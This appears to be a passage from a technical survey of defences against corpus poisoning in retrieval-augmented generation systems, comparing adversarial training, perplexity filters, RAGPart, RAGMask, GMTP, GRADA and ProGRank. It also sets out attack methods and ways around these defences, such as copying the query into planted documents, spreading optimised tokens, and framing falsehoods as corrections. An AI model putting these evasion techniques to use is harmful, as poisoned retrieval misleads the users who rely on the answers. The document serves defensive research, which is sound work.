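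The adversarially trained retriever had higher recall on poisoned data, at 0.318 to 0.327, than on clean data. Adding documents to a corpus cannot raise recall, because new documents can only push existing ones down the ranking. The clean and poisoned tests must therefore have differed in some other way, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the attack's effect.

### Keeping the ranking stable

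The strongest results come from rerankers, which usually process a query and a document together and reorder the results of a faster search. In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a method called PIAT to defend rerankers against an attacker who raises an existing document's rank by replacing words with synonyms.

Liu and colleagues divide the ranking error under attack into natural error, on documents that the model ranks wrongly without an attack, and boundary error, on documents that it ranks correctly but that an attacker could move. Boundary error is hard to measure directly because people have judged the relevance of only a few documents. Liu and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the expected rate at which an attack changes a document's position. A developer can estimate this rate from the model's own rankings,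 without relevance labels.

PIAT therefore trains the model to rank well and to keep its ranking stable under attack:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary loss, which is lower when relevant documents rank above irrelevant ones. $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much the ranking changes when some of the documents have been attacked. Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and lower values put more emphasis on stability.

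In one version, $L_{\text{adv}}$ compares each document's share of the total score before and after the attack:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{P'_j}$$

Suppose three documents have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attack on the third changes them to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The loss is then 0.37, but it would have been zero if the shares had stayed the same. Two other versions, based on the ranking losses ListNet and ListMLE, compare the order of the whole list.

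For training, Liu and colleagues attacked ten documents for each of 100,000 MS MARCO queries, changing up to 20 words per document. They tested the rerankers on 1,000 other queries. The table shows the results for BERT trained with the ListNet version of PIAT and $\lambda=0.5$. MRR@10 is the mean reciprocal rank, counting only the top ten results. Attack success is the percentage of altered documents that rose in the ranking.

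| Training | Clean MRR@10 | MRR@10 under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonym changes | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| CertDR | 0.3202 | 0.3026 | 56.9% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |

Plain adversarial training, which adds the altered documents to the training data, lowered clean MRR@10 by 2.3%, and by 5.9% on an older reranker, ConvKNRM. PIAT gave better protection and slightly better clean rankings on all three models tested. For BERT, the gain on clean queries was statistically significant with the ListMLE version but not with the ListNet version. Liu and colleagues credit the stability term, which lets the model learn from many documents without relevance labels.

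CertDR can guarantee that certain word changes will not push a document into the top results. It lowered clean MRR@10 by 16%, the largest drop in the comparison, yet more attacks succeeded against it than against PIAT, although the study measured attack success slightly differently for CertDR.

Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in PIAT from 0.2 to 0.8 and still found a trade-off between clean rankings and protection against attack. Very high values made the model much easier to attack while barely improving clean rankings, and very low values added only a little protection but noticeably worsened clean rankings.

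Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) later found a less favourable balance between robustness and ranking quality in dense retrievers. Their paper, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, compared several training methods, including adversarial training in the style of PIAT. Adversarial training produced the most robust retrievers, but their ordinary ranking was poor. The robustness score combined resistance to ranking attacks with performance on unfamiliar datasets, so it does not directly measure protection from planted documents.

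To address this, they adjust the balance between quality and robustness during training instead of fixing $\lambda$ in advance. At each step, the method estimates how far the model is from the best available combination of the two, then changes their weights. They report that this matched the combined gains from several times as much data or a model several times as large. These results use a score based on the relevant passage's share against 256 random passages, so they do not translate directly into nDCG@10.

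### Attacks left out of training

The tests of RAGuard, SimLM and PIAT each used the same kind of attack for training and evaluation. The PIAT paper leaves other attacks to future work. Kumar and colleagues warn that their retriever may fail to demote documents optimised with gradients, and they have not yet tested it against the attacks in PoisonedRAG.

Research on detecting manipulated documents gives some reason to doubt that adversarial training works beyond its training examples. Tamber and Lin describe earlier classifiers that recognised only the manipulations they had been trained to find. Their own classifiers often missed inserted text, especially on unfamiliar subjects. Adversarial training of a retriever relies on a similar set of examples, although a retriever does not classify text as manipulated.

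Different attacks may also require different training examples. Training on jumbled words may not protect a retriever from fluent passages that open with the user's question. Training against those passages could make ordinary search worse, because pages that repeat a question often answer it, and the retriever might learn to avoid them all. No experiment described here measured either effect.

Testing the retrained model with old attack documents could also make it look safer than it is. HotFlip documents made for one retriever seldom work on another, so documents made before retraining might fail even if the new model were just as easy to attack. The tester has to optimise new documents against the new weights, as an attacker would. Li, Lupart and colleagues do not say whether they did this. To find out whether the model is also protected against types of attack it wasn't trained on, developers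 would also need to keep at least one type, such as passages that copy the user's question, out of training and use it only for the final test.

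## Filtering, partitioning and re-scoring documents at search time

An operator who can't retrain the retriever can act on the documents instead. Filters discard documents that look suspicious. Partitioning splits each document into pieces so that a planted phrase has less influence on the document's ranking. Re-scoring keeps every document but lowers the scores of those that show signs of manipulation.

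These methods work well against documents that contain strings of optimised words. Their effect on search quality when no documents are poisoned varies widely. One simple filter left nDCG@10 almost unchanged, while a partitioning method called RAGPart caused about a third of previously successful searches to fail.

### Perplexity filters

HotFlip, the attack that replaces words one at a time, usually produces jumbled text, which a language model can recognise by its perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this is

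$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The filter discards any text above a threshold.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, took irrelevant documents and altered them so that they would rank highly for chosen queries. They measured perplexity with the small language model GPT-2. On Natural Questions, the unaltered documents had a perplexity of 143. Copying the query into them lowered it to 119, and rewriting them fluently lowered it to 74. The perplexity of the HotFlip documents depended on the retriever under attack:

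| Retriever attacked | HotFlip, tokens together | HotFlip, tokens spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 |
| GTE Large | 224 | 447 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a language model, AdvRAGgen, to produce the fluent rewrites. It learned to keep a document's meaning while moving the document's vector closer to the query's, and the training penalised it for copying the query.

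Most of the jumbled documents stand out clearly, but a perplexity threshold low enough to catch the copied queries and fluent rewrites would also discard ordinary text. The filter would also miss the HotFlip documents aimed at Multilingual E5 when the optimised tokens were together. That attack succeeded only 18% of the time with 30 search steps, but 90% of the time in a smaller test with 100 steps. The paper does not report the perplexity of the documents from the 100-step test.

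An attacker can also make optimised text more natural. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity threshold of 200 on documents retrieved by Contriever. This filter removed at least 99.8% of PoisonedRAG documents containing 30 HotFlip tokens. Against AdvDecoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose natural-sounding words, it removed 86.7% on Natural Questions but only 2.1% on MS MARCO.

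The version of PoisonedRAG without optimised tokens is much harder to filter. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applied a GPT-2 perplexity threshold to the attack's original passages for Natural Questions and missed every one of them. With the question in front, perplexity separated planted and clean passages better than chance (AUROC 0.77), but not at the threshold the filter used. A filter's success on one corpus is a poor guide to its success on another, since the threshold missed only 6.2% of the passages that the same paper generated for a medical corpus using the attack's template.

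One refinement, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), splits each text into two chunks and measures the difference in perplexity between them. The difference should be large if only one chunk contains an optimised string, but it can be small if the whole document is jumbled. For example, chunks with perplexities of 900 and 920 would differ by only 20. The method therefore also checks the higher of the two values.

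### The number of clean documents lost

Planted documents are usually rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can discard many more clean documents than planted ones. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 passages among 21 million, as Long and colleagues did, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean passages:

| | Passages | Removed | Left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
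| Clean | about 21 million | about 210,000 | about 20.8 million |

Only about 4% of the passages the filter removes are planted. It would have to flag less than 0.043% of clean passages for most of what it removes to be planted.

The remaining 1,000 planted passages may still be enough for an attack, since Li and colleagues needed only 50 against Contriever.

The effect of losing 210,000 clean passages on search quality depends on which passages the filter removes. If its mistakes fell at random, about 1% of relevant passages would disappear and nDCG@10 would fall by roughly 1%. The loss is larger if the filter tends to flag passages that users need, for instance because they contain rare names or technical terms.

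Filtering only the retrieved documents avoids scanning the whole corpus, and during an attack planted documents make up a much larger share of the retrieved documents than of the corpus. But most queries may involve no attack. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, independently of one another, it removes at least one document from the top ten for about 10% of these queries. At an error rate of 5%, it does so for about 40%. The system can fill the gaps with documents from further down the list, but these are usually less relevant.

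### Filters for copied queries

Because perplexity filters miss documents that copy the query, an operator could check for copying directly. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that does this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. It rejects documents that contain too many of the query's words, giving rare words more weight. They planted five documents for each query in two BEIR collections, SciFact and NFCorpus.

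Copying the query into planted documents was a very effective attack on the dense retriever BGE-small. At least one planted document reached the top ten for every query, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact. Adding malicious instructions after the copied query barely changed the score, to 0.271.

Sung and colleagues tested the filter on a search system that combined BM25 with an older vector method. Rejecting documents that covered at least 95% of the query's weighted words removed every document that copied the whole query. But on the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight useful words, documents containing just four of those words, chosen at random, reached the top ten 89.5% of the time. Four words were about 40% of the useful words in each query, and many genuine answers share at least that much. Sung and colleagues found that filtering by overlap can sharply reduce search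 quality when there is no attack.

In the same study, maximal marginal relevance, which reorders results to make them less repetitive, did not change how often planted documents appeared in the top ten. One likely reason is that the method always keeps the highest-scoring document, and removing near-duplicates of a planted document still leaves one copy.

### RAGPart

RAGPart, one of the two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues propose, does not try to identify planted documents. It relies on the tendency of dense retrievers to give a fragment of a document a vector similar to that of the whole. It works as follows:

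1. Split each document into $N$ fragments and encode each one separately.
2. Form every combination of $k$ fragments and average the vectors in each combination.
3. Search once for each combination, using its averaged vectors to represent the documents.
4. Return the documents that appear most often across the result lists.

Choosing three of five fragments gives ten combinations, and so ten result lists. Suppose fragments A and B of a planted document contain poison, while C, D and E are clean. One combination, CDE, contains no poison. Six combinations contain one poisoned fragment, and three contain both: ABC, ABD and ABE.

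A simpler approach would join the text of each combination before encoding it. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one poisoned fragment is then enough to control the result, because the encoder reads the poison together with the clean text. The number of poisoned combinations is

$$\binom{5}{3}-\binom{3}{3}=10-1=9$$

RAGPart encodes the fragments first, so clean vectors dilute the poisoned one. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a combination now counts as poisoned only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments:

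$$\binom{5}{3}-\binom{3}{3}-2\binom{3}{2}=10-1-6=3$$

Poison affects only three of the ten searches, so clean documents should win the vote. The simpler approach fails because poison affects nine. The argument also assumes that the ten searches would return the same clean documents if there were no attack. If three fragments contain poison, the number of affected searches rises from three to seven, and RAGPart also loses its guarantee.

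Each planted document's share of poisoned combinations must be below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of planted documents, so the limit falls as more are planted. A share of three in ten is below the limit for two planted documents (a third) but above the limit for three (a quarter). PoisonedRAG normally plants five for each question.

The assumption that one poisoned fragment cannot control an average is unproven. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a fragment with an unusually long vector, which they consider hard to produce and easy to detect. But when Li and colleagues attacked Contriever in 2025, their planted documents had vectors of length 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. Suppose an attacker could produce a fragment with a vector of that length and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a query vector of length 1, and the other two fragments in the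 combination contributed nothing. The average would score $8.51 \times 0.5 / 3 = 1.42$, while an ordinary document with a vector of length 1.69 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 would score 1.35. Scaling all the fragment vectors to the same length before averaging would remove the advantage of a longer vector.

### RAGMask

RAGMask, the other defence from Pathmanathan and colleagues, looks for words that have too much influence on a document's score. It has these steps:

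1. Retrieve more documents than the system needs.
2. Divide each one into segments of $m$ tokens.
3. Hide one segment at a time and measure how far the document's similarity to the query falls.
4. Permanently hide any segment whose removal lowers the similarity by at least a limit $\delta$.
5. Score the edited documents again and return the best ones.

If a document's similarity is 0.80 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a segment is kept if removing it lowers the similarity to 0.78, but discarded if removing it lowers the similarity to 0.55. This discards an optimised string that gives an irrelevant document its high rank, but it may also discard the sentence that makes a good document relevant, especially if no other sentence names the subject of the query.

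### What the two methods cost

The table shows results on Natural Questions for RAGPart with five fragments in combinations of three. Clean success is the percentage of ordinary queries for which the retriever finds at least one relevant document. Attack success is the percentage for which it returns a document rewritten by AdvRAGgen.

| Retriever | Clean success: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Attack success: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
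|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 | 54 | 69 | 91 | 6 | 8 |
| ANCE | 55 | 18 | 35 | 79 | 3 | 8 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 76 | 80 | 81 | 7 | 4 |
| GTE Large | 69 | 49 | 59 | 70 | 5 | 7 |

Both defences nearly stopped the attack, and they did about as well or better against HotFlip and copied queries. No attack succeeded more than 9% of the time on this dataset.

RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced clean success substantially, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe them as preserving search quality. Averaged over the four retrievers, clean success fell from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, it fell from 58.5% to 39% with RAGPart and to 44% with RAGMask. Contriever lost 24 points on Natural Questions with RAGPart, even though its training treats random pieces of a document as equivalent to the whole, which should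 suit that method.

The figures for RAGMask come from different settings. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured clean success with segments of one token and attack success with segments of ten. A separate set of tests on FiQA varied the settings for one retriever:

| Limit $\delta$ | Segment length | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 73% | 28% |
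| 0.05 | 25 | 71% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 74% | 22% |

The paper reports 74% clean success and 95% attack success without a defence. By these figures, hiding 25 tokens at a time with a limit of 0.05 almost stopped the attack and lowered clean success by three points, a much better trade-off than the main results suggest.

Part of the protection is unexplained, however. With a limit of 0.5, the results were the same for every segment length, which suggests that the method was no longer masking anything. Attack success was still only 57%, so something else may have lowered it.

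RAGPart lowers clean success more when it splits documents into more fragments. In the same tests, with combinations of three, clean success fell from 60% with five fragments to 45% with ten and 26% with 20. Shorter fragments contain less of the context the retriever relies on.

Averaging all five fragments gave the same 60% clean success as using combinations of three, but cut attack success from 14% to 7%. A single combination of all five produces only one result list, so there is no vote. In this test, voting therefore added no benefit over averaging alone.

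### Intersection and majority voting

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried a stricter rule called intersection, which returns only documents that appear in all ten lists. If there are none, it picks at random from everything retrieved. A planted document is excluded if it is missing from even one list, but so is a relevant one. If a relevant document had a 90% chance of appearing in each list, and the lists were independent, it would almost always appear in more than half of them but would appear in all ten only 35% of the time. Real lists share fragments, so they tend to agree more than independent lists would.

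The table shows averages over the four retrievers on FiQA, again with five fragments in combinations of three and AdvRAGgen as the attack.

| Method and voting rule | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RAGPart, majority | 39% | 9% |
| RAGPart, intersection | 22% | 3% |
| Joining text first, majority | 51% | 65% |
| Joining text first, intersection | 34% | 23% |

With RAGPart, intersection lowered attack success by about six points and clean success by almost 18 points. Joining the text first preserved more clean quality under majority voting, but attack success was still 65%.

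### Computing time and storage

RAGPart does most of its computation before search time. Encoding five fragments takes about as much computation as encoding the whole document, but encoding ten joined combinations takes six times as much. At search time, the system compares the query with ten vectors per document, so searching DPR's 21 million passages takes 210 million comparisons. If scores are dot products, the system could store only the five fragment vectors and average their scores, because the score of an averaged vector equals the average of the individual vectors' scores.

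RAGMask needs no extra index but runs the encoder many times per query. For 20 documents of 200 tokens each, it requires 400 encodings with ten-token segments and 4,000 with one-token segments. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that this still takes less computation than defences that run a large language model separately on every retrieved document.

### GMTP

Kim and colleagues' method, GMTP, combines RAGMask's search for influential words with a check on whether they fit the text. For each retrieved document, it uses gradients to find up to ten tokens that most affect the similarity score. It then hides each one and uses BERT to predict it from the surrounding words. Optimised tokens are hard to predict because they have little to do with their context. GMTP averages the five lowest probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden tokens, and discards the document if the result is below a tenth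 of the average for known relevant documents.

The table shows results with Contriever. The first three numeric columns give nDCG@10 on ordinary queries without an attack, and the last two give the percentage of retrieved planted documents that each filter removed across the three datasets. The vector-length filter discards documents whose vectors are unusually long.

| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG removed | AdvDecoding removed |
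|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.515 | – | – |
| Perplexity | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 99.8–100 | 2.1–86.7 |
| Vector length | 0.425 | 0.383 | 0.432 | 100 | 95.3–100 |
| GMTP | 0.452 | 0.519 | 0.386 | 98.7–99.4 | 96.7–100 |

The perplexity filter barely reduced search quality on clean data, and it detected jumbled text as well as the other defences did. GMTP also detected the more natural-sounding AdvDecoding documents, but it lowered nDCG@10 by 7% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 25% on MS MARCO.

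Kim and colleagues report that GMTP wrongly removes only about 5% of legitimate documents. Random mistakes at that rate could hardly reduce nDCG@10 by 25%, so the filter probably removes relevant documents more often than others. A likely reason, given by Kim and colleagues, is that relevant documents can contain rare but important words that BERT predicts poorly. For example, a document about an obscure drug may rank highly because it names the drug, but GMTP may discard it because that name is hard to predict.

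With DPR as the retriever, GMTP appeared to improve clean nDCG@10 on Natural Questions from 0.418 to 0.478 for the PoisonedRAG queries. The baseline may be wrong, because the paper also lists 0.418 as the undefended score for a different set of queries with the word "iPhone" added. On those queries, GMTP lowered the score to 0.389.

### GRADA

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, compare the retrieved documents with one another. Genuine results for a query usually overlap in content, while a planted document may resemble the query without resembling the other results. GRADA retrieves ten documents and links each pair with a weight:

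$$w_{ij}=\max\left(\text{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\left[\text{sim}(i,q)+\text{sim}(j,q)\right],\,0\right)$$

The first term rewards similarity between two documents, and the rest penalises similarity to the query $q$. If $\alpha=0.4$, the link between two genuine documents with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.6 to the query has a weight of 0.32. The link between one of these and a planted document with a similarity of 0.95 to the query but only 0.35 to the genuine document has a weight of zero. GRADA then passes scores along the links, as Google's PageRank does with web pages, and keeps the five highest-scoring documents.

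Zheng and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG document per question and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the attacker's false answer and the percentage of clean answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GRADA | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
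| HotpotQA | 59.0 | 10.0 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| Natural Questions | 55.7 | 3.0 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| MS MARCO | 46.5 | 8.5 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

GRADA caused little or no loss of clean accuracy on two datasets but a 14-point loss on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require more than one document, and the second may have little in common with the first. A version of GRADA without the penalty for resembling the query kept clean accuracy at 64.0% on HotpotQA, but the attack still succeeded 48.6% of the time.

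The loss of accuracy also depends on the language model. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, clean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 32.0% on HotpotQA and from 66.7% to 54.7% on Natural Questions. GRADA adds only about 0.05 seconds per query.

Planted documents can also support one another, so GRADA works less well when there are many of them. It removed only 38% of planted documents when they made up half of those retrieved. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a similar weakness in a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. The detector stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks when the language model read one planted passage, but none when the model read five, because a planted passage is hard to recognise as unusual when all the others are planted too.

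Dahal and Xiong also question counting an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears in the text, which is how Zheng and colleagues measure success. They checked 20 answers that TrustRAG, another defence, seemed to have changed from safe to attacked. Only six endorsed the false answer, while the other 14 mentioned it but questioned or rejected the evidence for it. The attack success rates for GRADA may therefore be too high.

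### ProGRank

*ProGRank* uses gradients to test documents at search time, not to train the model. It assumes that an optimised document may owe its high score to a few fragile features. If so, small random changes should affect that document more than they affect a naturally relevant one.

For each query and candidate passage, the program randomly hides about a tenth of the passage's tokens and switches off parts of the encoder. It then computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small group of weights in one layer. It repeats this 20 times and compares the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_R$ in two ways.

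**Representational consistency** measures whether the gradients agree:

$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

Rep is 1 if all the gradients are identical, 0.71 for two gradients of equal length at right angles, and 0 for two of equal length in opposite directions, because they cancel. The penalty is $-\log(\text{Rep})$, so it grows as the gradients agree less.

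**Dispersion risk** measures how far each gradient is from the average, relative to the average's length. ProGRank converts these distances into stability scores and uses a value near the bottom of the range. A passage that is stable in most runs but very unstable in a few can therefore get a large penalty. The maximum penalty is 6.

A score gate decides how much of the penalties to apply:

$$\tilde s = s - \sigma(s-\mu)\,(P_{\text{dispersion}}+P_{\text{consistency}})$$

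Here $s$ is the original similarity, $\mu$ is a score near the top of the candidate list, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The gate is meant to concentrate the penalties on high-scoring passages, because low-scoring ones are unlikely to reach the user.

As written, the formula hardly does this. The scores are cosine similarities, so two passages rarely differ by more than 0.5, and over that range the gate only varies between 0.38 and 0.62. The penalties are also large compared with the scores. If two passages have relative deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, their dispersion penalties are about 1.4 and 2.4. Multiplying these by a gate value of 0.5 leaves a gap of about 0.5, which could easily outweigh the difference in relevance and push a useful passage with unstable gradients far down the ranking.

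The ProGRank experiments compared ProGRank with GRADA and GMTP on 100 queries per dataset, each with 50 clean candidate passages. Clean performance is measured by word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for HotpotQA, exact matches for Natural Questions, and overlap in word order (ROUGE-L) for MS MARCO. A language model judged attack success, which is averaged over three attacks.

| Defence | HotpotQA, clean | Natural Questions, clean | MS MARCO, clean | Attack success on the three datasets | Seconds per query |
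|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 | 0.175 | 0.235 | 91%, 76%, 89% | – |
| GRADA | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.251 | 8%, 6%, 3% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 2%, 9%, 7% | 14.6 |
| ProGRank | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 4.7 |

ProGRank gave the best protection. When an attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false text and not the correct one, attacks against ProGRank still succeeded just 1.1%, 0% and 3.3% of the time.

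ProGRank's clean score fell by 31% on HotpotQA, where GRADA and GMTP also did badly. Its gain on Natural Questions and loss on MS MARCO are less certain, because both scores varied by about 0.1 between runs. All of these figures measure answers, and the paper reports no clean nDCG@10, so the direct effect on ranking is unknown.

Because the candidate pools were small, it is also unclear how the method would perform on a full corpus. An operator could keep the computing time manageable by applying it to the top results of an ordinary search, but the paper leaves that test to future work.

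### Attacks designed around these defences

To get past perplexity filters, AdvDecoding already chooses words for naturalness as well as similarity. An attacker could evade GMTP by using fewer optimised words. Kim and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG documents with only one optimised token and found that GMTP removed between 50% and 70% of those that DPR retrieved. But fewer of these documents reached the top ten. On Natural Questions, DPR retrieved 282 of the 1,000 planted documents when they had one optimised token and 678 when they had ten.

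RAGPart's voting argument fails if an attacker puts poison in every fragment. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a version of HotFlip that spreads tokens throughout the document, and it succeeded at most 8% of the time against combinations of three fragments. However, they chose the tokens to improve the whole document's vector. An attacker who knew about RAGPart could optimise each fragment separately or copy the query into all of them.

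ProGRank's experiments included attacks designed to evade its instability signals. As judged by the language model, these attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on HotpotQA, 3.4% on Natural Questions and 1.9% on MS MARCO. These low rates are encouraging, but the paper gives few details of how the attacks worked, so it is hard to tell how strong they were.

Another defence combines dense retrieval with BM25, so that a planted document has to match the query's words as well as its vector. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), this lowered the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 38% to 0% in 50 trials. When the attacker optimised for both kinds of search, the rate rose to between 20% and 44%. An attacker can match both more simply by copying the query into the planted document.

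### Relevant documents that are false

Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Mount Everest is in Spain. It matches the question "Where is Mount Everest located?" well because it is on the right subject and gives a location. It needs no optimised words, so it has no jumbled text for a perplexity filter or GMTP to find. RAGPart may keep it because every fragment is relevant, and its gradients may be as stable as a true document's.

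These methods have mostly not been tested on naturally written false documents. The attacks on RAGPart and RAGMask began with irrelevant documents and made them retrievable. All three attacks in the ProGRank experiments added optimised strings. Kim and colleagues say that GMTP may struggle with naturally written false documents and that they have not tested it on any. GRADA could help if several true documents agreed with one another and differed from the false one, but a false document can share almost all its wording with a true one.

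Attackers can also present a false claim as a correction. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* describes attacks that add timestamps, signs of authority, or phrases such as "the latest data confirms". A genuine update would look much the same, so a filter that rejected such wording would also remove some of the newest and most useful documents.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that retrieval defences cannot solve this problem, because a retriever measures similarity in meaning and cannot check facts. They suggest training on harder negatives or checking the evidence when the language model writes its answer.

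## Why defences cost search quality, and when they do not

Some defences against planted documents, such as RAGPart, made ordinary searches much worse. Others, such as a simple perplexity filter, barely changed them. According to a common belief, a stronger defence must lower ranking accuracy on clean queries. The argument for this has three premises:

- Useful rare training examples resemble poison.
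- A defence cannot tell the two apart, so it weakens or discards both.
- A retriever needs the rare examples to rank well.

All three can hold, especially when DP-SGD trains a model on data with rare classes. None always holds, so defences often reduce search quality but don't have to. A defence can also lower quality for unrelated reasons. Krum, for example, discards most of the honest updates, whether or not they are unusual.

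### Why useful examples can resemble poison

Hong and colleagues based gradient shaping on the observation that poisoned examples tend to produce large gradients. Useful rare examples often do too, because the model also makes large errors on them.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) measured the effect on the MNIST handwritten digits. The experiment kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8, so a random batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, while those for the common digits were shorter than 3. After ten epochs, all the lengths had fallen below 1.

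Discarding rare examples can increase a model's error. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise such examples to come close to the lowest possible error. Large datasets contain many unusual cases, and a model may see too few examples of each to learn a general rule. The paper counts an example's label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on that example but probably would not have without it.

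*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) adds that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled ones, in which case a model has to memorise some useless examples to learn the useful ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that, in a linear setting, memorising rare features can also help with new cases that combine them. By analogy, a retriever that had memorised one example about a rare drug and another about a rare disease might do better on a query that mentions both.

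However, some poison does not look like a rare example. Steinhardt and colleagues' attack used 3,970 copies of one coat, and Long and colleagues put grammatical mistakes in a fifth of all training pairs. A defence that looked for suspicious repetition would put fewer rare examples at risk than one that limited large gradients.

### How clipping and noise affect a rare class

In the MNIST experiment, ordinary training produced a model that recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of the other digits. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%. With both, the model recognised only 77% of 8s but still 98% of 2s.

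Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the result to the interaction between clipping and noise. With noise alone, the gradients of the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, they could still update some parts of the model that the other digits did not affect. With both, the noise was about as large as the clipped gradients, so the model kept making large errors on the 8s and could not correct them. The average gradient for the 8s, measured before clipping, rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs.

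Suppose that three examples of the digit 8 in a batch each have a gradient of length 100. A clipping norm of 1 reduces the length of their combined gradient from at most 300 to at most 3. With a noise multiplier of 0.8, the noise across the model's 431,000 weights has a length of about 525. The same noise affects the learning of a common digit, but each batch contains about ten times as many examples of it.

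In this experiment, leaving out the noise would have reduced the loss on the 8s from 20 points to four. Operators who need no privacy guarantee can leave it out.

How much accuracy a group loses depends on more than its rarity. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify photographs of plants and animals, private training hurt most of the smaller classes, but the model still did well on reptiles, which were also relatively rare. When the task was to guess people's ages from photographs, private training reduced accuracy most for the groups on which the ordinary model already did badly.

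Developers can reduce the unequal losses by changing how they clip. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the clipping norm during training but keeps it at or above a set minimum. This improved accuracy on the worst-served class. The minimum would also let poisoned gradients keep more of their length, so a developer using the method against poisoning would have to check both effects.

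*Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that, at a fixed level of privacy, a smaller clipping norm can postpone the accuracy gap between groups because training then adds less noise. With extreme noise, the model guesses at random for all groups.

### Telling useful examples from harmful ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, showed that without assumptions about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose every film review containing a certain actor's name is negative. An attacker may have planted the pattern, or critics may dislike the actor's films. The reviews and their labels would look the same in both cases.

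The result does not rule out detection when the defender has additional information. Khaddaj and colleagues' method can detect a backdoor with a theoretical guarantee if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. The defender may also know who supplied each training pair, have a small set of trusted pairs, or use a language model to judge whether a passage answers a query.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the last of these on natural labelling errors in retrieval data. Human assessors usually mark only one or two relevant passages per query, and developers then choose hard negatives from the rest. Some of these negatives actually answer the query. Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to search about 680,000 training pairs for such mistakes and GPT-4o to check the ones it found. They then trained the E5 retriever on different versions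 of the data. The table gives nDCG@10 on BEIR.

| Treatment of the mistakes | Mean of 16 datasets | Mean of 7 datasets not used in training | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.595 |
| Delete every affected pair | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.573 |
| Delete only the mislabelled negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.598 |
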